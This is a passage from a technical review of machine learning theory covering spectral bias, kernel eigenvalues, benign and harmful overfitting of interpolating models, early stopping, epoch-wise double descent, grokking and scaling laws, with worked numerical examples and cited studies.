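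Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to aliasing. The full parity function has no power near frequency zero, but a random sample of it does. The network fits these spurious low frequencies first and then, as they put it, compromises the high ones. The order of learning is not essential to the failure, because a smooth kernel's penalty already favours a slowly varying function through the 200 points.

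*On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* explains the failure with an upper bound on the error, which is large for such targets. A large upper bound allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one. Simon and colleagues supply the missing lower bound for every rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one whose value stays the same when both inputs rotate together. These include the kernels of wide fully connected networks.

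The proof is short. Each subset of the d inputs has its own parity function, and these 2^d functions are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Their eigenvalues depend only on the size of the subset. Yang and Salman's ordering then puts the full parity function last among the 2^(d−1) parities whose subset size is odd, if d is odd, or even, if d is even. The learnabilities add up to at most n, so its own is at most n/2^(d−1), and the expected squared error is at least

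(1 − n/2^(d−1))².

For ten inputs and 200 examples, the error is at least 0.37, compared with 1 for always answering zero. For 31 inputs, an error below 0.25 requires about 537 million examples. The bound does not strictly cover Xu and colleagues' network, which had a finite width and was trained with Adam, but it shows that a smooth kernel would fail in the same way.

### Networks that learn features

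With a fixed kernel, alignment is set before training starts. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, a problem on which ordinary networks are not limited in this way. The label is the product of only k of the d inputs, and the network has to learn which k.

The experiments covered 15 configurations, from two-layer networks with 1,000 units down to a single unit with an oscillating activation. Each was tested on 10, 20 and 30 inputs, with the answer depending on a subset of k inputs, for k from 2 to 4. Every step used fresh random examples, so memorising would not have helped. With at least one of four learning rates, each configuration reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 new examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. This criterion is generous, but luck cannot explain the result, because 30 inputs have 27,405 possible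 subsets of four, and the wrong subset gives 50 per cent accuracy.

No small fixed kernel can do this. A network's tangent kernel has at most as many independent features as the network has weights, about 320 for ten ReLU units and 30 inputs. Barak and colleagues show that a kernel fails to learn at least one parity if its number of features, multiplied by the squared size of the weights placed on them, is well below the number of possible parities. The small networks must therefore have changed their features during training.

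A bias towards low-degree patterns inside each unit helps the network to find a function that, as a whole, is a high-degree pattern. A ReLU unit whose incoming weights all equal 1 is active when its inputs sum to at least zero, so it takes a majority vote. If input i is one of the k relevant inputs, the average gradient on its weight at the start of training measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. If input i is irrelevant, the gradient measures the correlation with a product of k + 1 inputs. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer inputs, so for even k the relevant weights receive larger gradients. The difference is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), and about d^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it.

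For most configurations, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly, although the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing steadily. When Barak and colleagues trained on a small fixed set of examples with weight decay, some networks fitted all the training labels long before they began to predict new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. A fixed kernel trained without a penalty, by contrast, stops learning once it fits every label.

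Feature learning also has limits. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, and no architecture can do much better with noisy gradients.

### How the kernel moves towards the task

The same kind of change occurs on images. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, recomputed the tangent kernel throughout the training of VGG19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each kernel covered 100 images and ten outputs, so it had 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted all its training labels, the average and the largest eigenvalue had each grown more than a hundredfold, and the large ones had grown fastest. The top 40 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70 per cent of the total.

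They also measured the effective rank, which counts roughly how many patterns share the total. If μⱼ is eigenvalue j divided by the sum, it equals

exp(−Σⱼ μⱼ log μⱼ).

With clean labels it fell to less than 10 per cent of its starting value early in training.

The favoured patterns also came to resemble the labels. Baratin and colleagues measured the similarity between the kernel and the class labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose during training and passed 0.5 for several intermediate layers. When they randomised many of the training labels, the kernel became much more similar to the true labels of test images than to the corrupted labels of training images.

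In a small example, the task was to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a central disk. During training, patterns shaped like the disk's boundary appeared among the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. This boundary is a sharp edge, so a kernel that has adapted in this way no longer simply prefers slowly varying functions.

Task-model alignment measured with the initial kernel can therefore understate how well a network will do. Baratin and colleagues argue that the kernel's change during training acts as an implicit regulariser because it concentrates learning on a few useful directions. Their evidence is partly correlational, since a complexity measure based on the changing kernel tracked generalisation better than several earlier measures. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (LeJeune and Alemohammad, 2023) gives a possible mechanism. It shows that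 letting linear models transform their features during training is equivalent to adding a penalty that favours approximately low-rank solutions, which depend on few directions.

A network can adapt its features during training and still learn patterns in the order a fixed kernel predicts. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime, each on a single Hermite polynomial of CIFAR-5m images or of Gaussian data. The kernel formula still predicted which polynomials took longer to learn, but the training time grew as λ^(−1/2), where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue, whereas with a fixed kernel it grows as 1/λ. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn instead of 100, so the preference for simple patterns was weaker but still present in these networks.

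Researchers are still developing a general theory for networks whose kernel changes during training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) follows the tangent kernel along the path that training takes and adds up its effect. This divides the possible changes in the training outputs into those that training can make, the "signal channel", and those it cannot, the "reservoir". The analysis needs the path of a training run, whereas the learning-curve formulas need only a kernel, a target and a sample size.

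## Can a model fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well?

A wide network trained to the end fits all the noise in its labels, so anything that keeps this noise from harming its predictions must come from how the smoothness penalty Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ shapes its outputs between the training points.

### Three outcomes

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows and the noise level stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, which for the squared loss is the noise variance σ². It is tempered if the error approaches a higher finite value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, for a classifier, rises to the level of random guessing.

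*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that all models that fit the same noisy labels exactly memorise the same amount of noise. Benign and tempered overfitting differ in how much that noise affects predictions at new inputs.

For a kernel trained without a penalty, the learning-curve formula from the previous section predicts that the learner recovers the whole target as n grows, and that the test error tends to E₀σ². If the eigenvalues fall as i^−α with rank i, the squared learnabilities sum to (1 − 1/α)n, so E₀ = α. Mallinar and colleagues obtained this value and the limits for slower and faster decay. In the table, d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie.

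| Eigenvalues by rank i | Example | Limit of test error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log² i) | no well-known kernel | σ² | benign |
| i^−(d+1)/d | Laplace kernel, wide ReLU networks | (1 + 1/d)σ² | tempered |
| exp(−i^(2/d)) | Gaussian kernel | infinite | catastrophic |

Noise does more harm when the kernel is more strongly biased toward smooth functions. A noisy label pulls the function away from the target at one training point, and a very smooth function can return to the target only gradually, so the error spreads over a wide neighbourhood. Of the three kernels, the Gaussian has the strongest bias toward low frequencies and the worst outcome. Adding a fixed positive ridge penalty makes the same kernels benign.

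Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks. They trained residual networks on noisy labels to tell 0s from 1s in photographs of house numbers. With early stopping, the test error approached zero. When training continued until the networks fitted every label, the test error levelled off at a value that rose with the amount of label noise.

### Where a model can hide the noise

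*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows which eigenvalues allow benign overfitting by the smallest-weight exact fit in linear regression with random features. Kernel methods are linear in their eigenfunctions, so the result carries over to them to the extent that the eigenfunctions behave like independent random features.

Set aside the k largest eigenvalues and call the rest the tail. Two numbers, both known as effective ranks, measure how evenly the tail is spread:

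r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}, R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If the tail consists of p equal eigenvalues, both numbers are p. If one eigenvalue dominates it, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Unless k* is itself of order n, the noise adds an expected error of, up to constant factors,

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the noise that reaches predictions through the tail. The model fits the noise at a training point by using the tail to build a bump there. The bump's height depends on the tail's contribution to the kernel at that point, which is about Σ λᵢ. At an unrelated input, the tail's contribution is a sum of terms with random signs, and the sum has typical size √(Σ λᵢ²). Each bump's squared value at such an input is therefore typically 1/R_k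 of its squared height, and n bumps together contribute n/R_k.

Overfitting is benign when k* is much smaller than n and R_{k*} is much larger than n, so that many small, similar eigenvalues absorb the noise. The sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, must also be small compared with n, or the tail absorbs the signal too. The tail acts as a ridge penalty. In the bounds that Wu and colleagues use, the effective penalty is the explicit penalty plus Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ/n, so it is positive even when the explicit penalty is zero.

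The example of eight equally spaced points on a circle shows the trade-off. Its flat kernel gave 800 frequencies the same eigenvalue and kept only 1 per cent of the signal cos θ. We now raise the eigenvalue to 1 for the sine and cosine at frequency 1 and set all the others to 0.001. The table compares this kernel with the two earlier ones. Its last column gives the average squared error that the noise causes around the circle, as a share of σ².

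| Kernel | Share of cos θ kept | Error due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| λ = 1/k² | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| Frequency 1 raised, the rest flat | 91.0% | 21.5% |

All three fits pass through every label. The last one recovers slightly less of the signal but reduces the error from noise by two thirds. Bartlett and colleagues' expression, with k = 2 and R₂ = 798, gives 2/8 + 8/798, or 26 per cent, close to the exact 21.5 per cent. The resulting function is a slow wave with a narrow spike at each training point.

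Equal eigenvalues do not ensure benign overfitting if there are too few of them. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives the example of d equal eigenvalues with d proportional to n. The ratio n/R then stays constant as n grows, so the conditions for benign overfitting fail.

Overfitting is also not benign when the eigenvalues follow a power law. For λᵢ = i^−2, the tail has r_k ≈ k and R_k ≈ 3k, so r_k and R_k can be much larger than n only if k is too, which makes the first term large. For eigenvalues that stay fixed as n grows and fall as i^−α log^−β i, Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues is barely finite.

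Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the dimension of the data grows with the sample size n. Even if the original eigenvalues fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to each of p input coordinates makes overfitting benign, provided that p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

### Why smooth interpolation fails in fixed dimension

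The formulas above treat eigenfunctions as random features, but several proofs need no such assumption. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) studies the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower. It proves that in any fixed odd dimension, the error of the minimum-norm interpolant stays above a positive constant no matter how much data there is, even if c is chosen after seeing the data.

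The proof covers every kernel width in two cases. If the kernel is wide, the interpolant is too smooth to return quickly to the target after fitting a noisy label. Most training points lie about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour, so the interpolant is wrong over a volume of about 1/n around each of them, and these volumes add up to a constant share of the space. If the kernel is narrow, the interpolant falls towards zero between the points and misses the target itself.

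Later work removed most of the restrictions. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) credits Buchholz with extending the result to every fixed dimension d for kernels whose functions have between d/2 and 3d/4 derivatives. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, again for any kernel width. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2023) proves for another large class that the error cannot fall faster than n^−ε for any positive ε. At a rate of n^−0.01, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by less than 5 per cent. The result covers wide networks trained to fit data on a sphere.

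The same constant floor can apply even when training doesn't quite reach the minimum-norm interpolant. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves it for any function whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. This includes functions learned by gradient descent that stops too late or by ridge regression with too small a penalty. On the sphere, the paper also removes the upper limit on smoothness, but that version of the floor holds only for the average over training sets.

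Another objection is that networks may use a different measure of smoothness. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, replace the squared size of the derivatives with their size raised to any power p of at least 1, which extends the result beyond kernels. They still guarantee a constant lower bound on the error of every interpolant whose norm is within a factor γ of the smallest, and this bound falls as γ rises. The proof requires the number of derivatives to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, so it does not cover the absolute-curvature penalty on ReLU networks with one input. They cite a result by Joshi and colleagues that, for such networks with the smallest weights, overfitting is tempered under the absolute loss and catastrophic under the squared loss.

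High-dimensional inputs can allow a model to fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, because a bump around one training point then affects very few new inputs. The number of dimensions required can be very large. Karhadkar and colleagues report a proof by Kornowski and colleagues that two-layer networks overfit benignly, on a task where the true label is constant, if the input dimension exceeds roughly n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million dimensions.

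The requirement is milder for kernels. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews the case where the number of samples n grows as d^γ, with d the input dimension. Interpolation reaches the best possible rate if the target is not too smooth relative to the kernel, and converges more slowly than the best method if the target is smoother. It fails to converge when γ is a whole number.

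### Wide networks on a line

In *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed very wide two-layer ReLU networks with a single input and noisy labels through both stages of training. They assumed that the target has a finite kernel norm. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/i². If training stops at a time proportional to n^(2/3), where n is the number of training examples, the error falls as n^(−2/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate for such targets.

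When the network was trained on n evenly spaced inputs for longer than a constant times n² log n, its output came within about √(log n)/n² of straight lines joining the data points, and its error stayed above a positive constant. Ignoring constants, the best stopping time for 1,000 examples is 100 and the interpolation time is about seven million.

The straight lines between points determine the size of the floor. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the noise in the output is (1 − u)ε₁ + uε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in the two labels. Its variance is ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages ⅔σ² over the interval. The approximate formula with α = 2 predicts an excess of σ², so it correctly predicts a floor but overstates its size by half.

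*Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023) extends the positive part of the result to networks with skip connections and d inputs. These networks reach the optimal rate if training stops at a time proportional to n^(d/(2d−1)).

Lai and colleagues offer an explanation for why classifiers seem to avoid this problem. A classifier reaches 100 per cent training accuracy once its outputs favour the labelled class for every training example, which can happen long before the loss approaches zero. Experimenters who stop there are stopping early without intending to. In tests on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, classifiers reached perfect training accuracy close to the best stopping time when labels were clean, and the gap widened as the researchers corrupted more labels. The explanation cannot cover every case, because Bartlett and colleagues state that the networks in Zhang, Bengio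 and colleagues' experiments reached essentially zero loss.

### Adding spikes

If smoothness forces the noise to spread, a rougher function might contain it. Haas and colleagues built a kernel to do this by adding a small, very narrow bump to an ordinary smooth kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_spike(x, x′).

The spike kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and is almost 0 when they differ by more than a tiny distance. If that distance is smaller than any gap between training points, the table of spike values is practically the identity matrix I. The equations for the exact fit become

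(K_smooth + ρI) α = y,

which are the equations of ridge regression with penalty ρ. At a new input the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the model predicts like ridge regression while passing through every noisy label.

Haas and colleagues proved that, in any fixed dimension, the error of this interpolant approaches the lowest possible value if ρ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow fast enough. In d dimensions, the spikes' width must shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d), which is about the distance between the two closest training points. With a suitable ρ, the error falls at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) uses the same construction to design kernels for quantum computers.

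They applied the idea to networks by adding a small, fast wave to the ReLU activation function, with amplitude about 0.014 and angular frequency 100. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully. The modified one soon fitted every point, and its test error was nearly optimal. Removing the wave from the trained network left a smooth function without the spikes.

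This is a small demonstration, and Haas and colleagues had to tune the wave, since other amplitudes and frequencies did worse. They do not know how to design such activations for more complex networks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a network predicts well because it ends up with few high frequencies. A strict preference for smooth functions can hurt a model that must fit noisy labels exactly. To predict well, such a model needs large eigenvalues for the slow part of the target and a long, nearly flat tail of small eigenvalues at high frequencies. It would still learn the slow part first, but its final function would contain many high frequencies.

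### When fitting everything is the best choice

All these failures concern a fixed noise level and ever more data. With low noise, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, find that fitting the labels exactly can be necessary for the best prediction. They consider kernels whose eigenvalues fall as i^−α and targets whose squared coefficients fall as i^−β. They measure the noise variance relative to the test error that the model would have with clean labels and no penalty. In the limit of large n, a zero ridge penalty is optimal exactly when this relative noise is at most

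(β − α) / (α(α − 1)).

For α = 2 and β = 3, the limit is one half. A ridge penalty large enough to raise the training error to a quarter of the test error then makes the test error at least 6 per cent worse than the best. If β is smaller than α, some penalty helps even without noise, but often only a little. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, the training error at the best penalty is only 11 per cent of the test error.

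This fits with the inconsistency proofs because the tolerable noise variance shrinks as the number of examples n grows, so any fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds it. The error on clean labels falls as n^−(β−1), so for β = 3, ten times as many examples reduce the tolerable noise variance a hundredfold.

Experiments with a convolutional tangent kernel on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 tested which side of the limit real data fall on. In kernel regression on all three datasets, a penalty at or near zero gave the lowest test error. Adding label noise made the best penalty positive, as the theory predicts. The two exponents, measured separately, predicted how the test error varied with the penalty, up to an overall constant. The learning curves showed no sign of a noise floor, so these benchmarks have almost no label noise of their own. Predicting well after fitting their labels exactly is therefore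 weak evidence that a smoothness preference can neutralise noise.

Heavy noise does not always rule out fitting to the end either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analyse a classification task in which the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. A share ε of the training labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. In this limit the kernel's table of similarities splits into a linear part, which can learn the rule, and a multiple of the identity, which comes from the kernel's higher-order terms and allows it to fit the random labels. Let b be the ratio of the second part's strength to the first's. A fully trained model then keeps a share

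s/(s + b)

of a direction in which the inputs have strength s. This is the ridge filter again, with b as a penalty built into the kernel.

If b is too small, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises, so training should stop early. If b is too large, the error falls throughout training, but the final model is worse than one with a better kernel would be. At the boundary between the two, the interpolating model has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Their formulas put the boundary at

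b = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

This gives 1.45 with 20 per cent random labels and still gives 0.57 with none, because labels of +1 and −1 are not a linear function of the inputs. Choosing the right kernel therefore requires knowing the noise level.

Farné and colleagues introduced this classification task. An experiment on CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of which had random labels, prompted the new analysis of it. In that experiment, the larger, deeper convolutional networks predicted best after they had fitted all the random labels. Theories of shallow networks that learn features have so far predicted the opposite. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a network would acquire a representation with the right balance.

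## Do networks in practice need to be stopped early?

In theory, training should stop early for a wide network if its labels are noisy and its inputs have few dimensions. Deep networks on real data only partly follow this pattern. They tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, but some improve again if training continues. Training of large language models usually stops long before they fit their training data.

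### Correct labels before wrong ones

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, extended the random-label experiment by randomising only some of the training labels, between 20 and 80 per cent. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 4,096 units per layer on MNIST digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels.

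They also estimated how complicated the learned function was. For each held-out image, they searched for a change of at most 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, that would flip the predicted class. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the networks went from learning real patterns to fitting noise. A high share means the output changes quickly near many images, so the share is a rough proxy for how high the function's frequencies are, although it only detects changes of class.

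In another test they trained a network on MNIST for one epoch (one pass through the data) from 100 starting points. With real data, the network got many images right in nearly every run, or wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, how often the network got each example right varied no more than chance would produce. Real data therefore contain patterns that many examples share, and the network learns those first.

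How much this protects a network depends on the source of the label errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random label errors on CIFAR images with mistakes by human annotators. It reported that, at the same noise level, networks memorised the human mistakes more easily, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. People probably make similar mistakes on similar images, which would make human errors a smoother pattern than random errors and quicker to learn.

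### A proof for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images. In the hardest case they gave half of the images a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so about 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. After 200 epochs the network fitted almost every corrupted label and predicted badly. When they stopped training early, its predictions matched the true labels of nearly all the training images, including the mislabelled ones.

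Their theorem explains a simpler version of this result. The inputs lie in K tight clusters, and all the inputs in a cluster share one true label, a number between −1 and 1. The labels of different classes are at least δ apart. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation, and only its input weights are trained, on the squared loss. If at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong, then with high probability gradient descent correctly classifies every input near a cluster centre after at most order K steps, apart from factors that measure how distinct the clusters are. The required width depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples.

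With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows wrong labels on up to a quarter of each cluster. With ten classes spaced evenly over the same range, δ is 2/9 and the limit is below 3 per cent. The MNIST result therefore goes far beyond what the theorem guarantees.

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the kernel. Two inputs in the same cluster have nearly the same gradient, so the kernel has about K large eigenvalues, whose patterns are constant within each cluster, and many small ones, whose patterns vary inside clusters. Suppose 100 images in a cluster have the true label 1, but 20 of them carry the label −1. Their average label is 0.6. The network soon outputs about 0.6 for all 100 images, which is closer to 1 than to −1. To fit the 20 exceptions, it has to learn the patterns with small eigenvalues, which it learns slowly. It also has to move its weights further, because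 the movement needed to give very different outputs to two inputs a distance ε apart grows as 1/ε.

A function that is constant on each cluster has a low frequency where the data lie, and the exceptions are sharp spikes. But the proof does not use frequency and requires only a gap between large and small eigenvalues. Li and colleagues looked for such a gap in a 20-layer convolutional network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Only 10 to 20 singular values of its table of gradients exceeded a tenth of the largest. The kernel's eigenvalues are the squares of these singular values, so only 10 to 20 exceeded 1 per cent of the largest.

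### When test error falls twice

Stopping at the first minimum of the test error can be a mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues reported epoch-wise double descent in deep networks, in which test error falls, rises while the network memorises wrong labels, and then falls again.

In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) measured the frequencies in the learned function during this process. They trained two families of convolutional network, ResNet and VGG, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and house numbers, with 10 per cent of the labels shuffled. At each epoch they picked 500 training images and moved each one a short way back and forth in a random direction. They recorded the network's outputs at 128 points along this path, took the Fourier transform, and computed each frequency's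 share of the total power.

The networks fitted low frequencies first. The share of high frequencies rose quickly as the networks memorised the wrong labels, as spectral bias predicts. It then fell during the second descent, even though the networks continued to fit the wrong labels. Learning therefore did not move only from low to high frequencies. The falling share means that the function became smoother relative to its overall size, but the high-frequency waves may not have become smaller, since growth in the low-frequency ones would also reduce the share.

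A different measurement gave a similar result. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tracked how steeply a network's output changes with its input, on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noisy labels. In convolutional networks wide enough to fit the training set, the steepness followed the same double descent as the test error. In narrower networks, neither the steepness nor the test error came down within 4,000 epochs.

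Zhang, Xiong and Wu used a small example to explain how a network can become smoother while it still fits noise. Their training data lay on two perpendicular lines in three-dimensional space, one for each class, with 51 points on each line and one wrong label on the first. Along the first line, the network kept adding high frequencies to fit the wrong label. Along a third line, which crossed the first at right angles and led away from the training data, the output became flatter once the network had memorised the wrong label. Accuracy away from the first line kept rising, while accuracy on it dipped slightly. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random direction almost always leads away from natural images, so the measurements on photographs probably reflect mainly the flattening away from the data.

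*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) offers a different explanation, in which the network learns some features much faster than others and the error from each feature has its own minimum. The filter for stopped training shows how this can work for two patterns with eigenvalues 1 and 1/1,000, true coefficients 1 and 2, and a noise variance of 1 in each.

| Training time | Error, fast pattern | Error, slow pattern | Total |
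|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.99 | 4.49 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 4.95 |
| 1,609 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

The total test error falls, rises as the model fits the noise in the fast pattern, and falls again when it learns the slow one. The model still learns its patterns strictly in order of eigenvalue, so a second descent in the test error is compatible with a fixed order of learning. The evidence against a one-way progression from low to high frequencies comes from the frequency measurements.

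Double descent also needs enough label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained 18-layer ResNets of various widths on CIFAR-10 and found no double descent at any width when fewer than 2.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. With 20 per cent wrong, double descent disappeared when the images kept only their 100 largest principal components. This fits the slow-feature explanation, since kernel theory predicts that networks learn the weak components last. The paper concludes that early stopping makes double descent safe to ignore in some of the cases where it does occur.

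### Grokking

Grokking is a more extreme delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data well. Power and colleagues first reported it in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on algorithmic tasks, and Barak and colleagues saw it on sparse parity. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (Zhou, Zhang and Xu, 2024) attributes it to a mismatch between the frequencies that training favours and those that dominate the test data.

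In the first experiment, the target was sin(6x) and the training set had 65 points. Of these, 20 were chosen because sin(x) and sin(6x) nearly agree there, and 10 more because sin(3x) and sin(6x) do. The sample therefore contained a strong low frequency that the target lacks. After 2,000 epochs the network's output resembled sin(x), and the test loss had risen. By epoch 35,000 the network had fitted sin(6x). With 65 evenly spaced points, or with 1,000 points, the network fitted sin(6x) without this delay.

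The second experiment used the parity of ten bits, where a random sample contains low frequencies that the full function lacks. A two-layer network trained on 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs fitted those frequencies first, and its test loss rose. Later it classified every test input correctly. The earlier kernel bound on parity does not rule this out, because it falls to zero at 512 examples.

In both experiments, learning low frequencies first delayed generalisation. Anyone who stopped training when the test loss began to rise would have kept a network that computed something like sin(x).

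In the third experiment, Zhou and colleagues reversed the order. They trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits from initial weights eight times their usual size, which made it start with strong high frequencies. Training accuracy rose quickly, and test accuracy rose much later. With ordinary initial weights, the two rose together. However, they used Adam for the large weights and plain stochastic gradient descent for the ordinary ones, so the size of the weights may not explain the whole difference.

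The frequency account fits all three cases, but partly because it allows a mismatch in either direction between the frequencies the network favours and those of the true function. Predicting grokking in advance would require knowing both. The first data set was also designed to be misleading.

Several other explanations compete with it:

- Liu and colleagues attribute grokking on ordinary data sets to large initial weights combined with weight decay, and Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this for a class of networks.
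- Kumar and colleagues attribute it to a change from the kernel regime to feature learning, which does not need weight decay.
- Merrill and colleagues, who studied sparse parity, describe a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.
- Thilak and colleagues, as *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) summarises their work, propose an implicit regulariser called the slingshot mechanism.

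Zhou and colleagues note that their MNIST network grokked without weight decay, and argue that their first two experiments can be explained without a change of regime. But they did not measure whether the kernel changed in those experiments, so frequency mismatch and feature learning could both have contributed. Nanda and colleagues also use Fourier analysis to explain grokking, but they apply it to the network's internal representation of numbers, so their frequencies are not function frequencies in the sense used here.

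### Training that ends before the data are fitted

Large language models train on most of their text once or a few times. With N new examples and step size γ, the total training time is about Nγ, which acts as a stopping time. The run therefore learns mainly the patterns whose eigenvalues exceed 1/(Nγ). If the eigenvalues fall as i^−a with rank i, these are roughly the first (Nγ)^(1/a) patterns. For a = 2, γ = 1 and a million examples, the run learns mainly the first 1,000 or so patterns.

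Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, used this effect to explain a puzzle about scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's test error to its size and the amount of training data. These formulas predict that error keeps falling as models grow, but under textbook theory a larger model should eventually do worse because it fits more noise.

In their linear model, the learner has M parameters and sees only M random combinations of the true features. It trains on N examples, each used once. If the target's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the error above the noise level is of order

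M^−(a−1) + N^−(a−1)/a.

The first term is the error from the part of the target that the model is too small to represent, and the second is the error from the part that the run is too short to learn. The error from fitting noise grows with the number of patterns learned. That number cannot exceed about (Nγ)^(1/a), however many parameters the model has, so making the model larger does not cause overfitting. When the amount of data limits performance, the noise error is smaller than the second term by a factor of about γ, up to logarithms. In a simulation with a = 1.5 and γ = 0.1, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.33.

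The formula fits the form of the scaling laws better than it fits their estimated exponents. It requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the exponent for size by a factor a, which is greater than 1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data in language models, which is roughly consistent. Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, which is inconsistent because the exponent for data is larger.

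### Using the data more than once

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) extended the theory to several passes over the data. If the target's squared coefficients fall as i^−b with b smaller than a, so that much of the target lies in weak patterns, repeated examples reduce the error as much as new ones would for up to about N^(a/b − 1) passes. The table gives the values of the paper's formulas for a = 2, b = 1.5, a million examples, a noise variance of 1 and a very large model, with all constants set to 1.

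| Passes | Patterns learned | Error from unlearned patterns | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

The ideal number of passes here is more than one but fewer than a thousand. It grows with the data set, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), another analysis of repeated passes in linear regression, reaches the same conclusion. If b is between a and a + 1, the target is concentrated in strong patterns and one pass already achieves the best rate.

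Language models behave similarly, at least qualitatively. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four passes over the same text worked about as well as training on new text. With up to seven passes, the simple scaling law failed and they needed a more complicated one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra passes made the noise error large enough to matter.

When one pass of training leaves many patterns unlearned, the final network depends directly on which patterns it learned first, unlike a network that fits every label. One-pass training also leaves less to explain about generalisation, because each batch is new data when the network trains on it. A low training loss during that pass therefore already means accurate prediction on new data.

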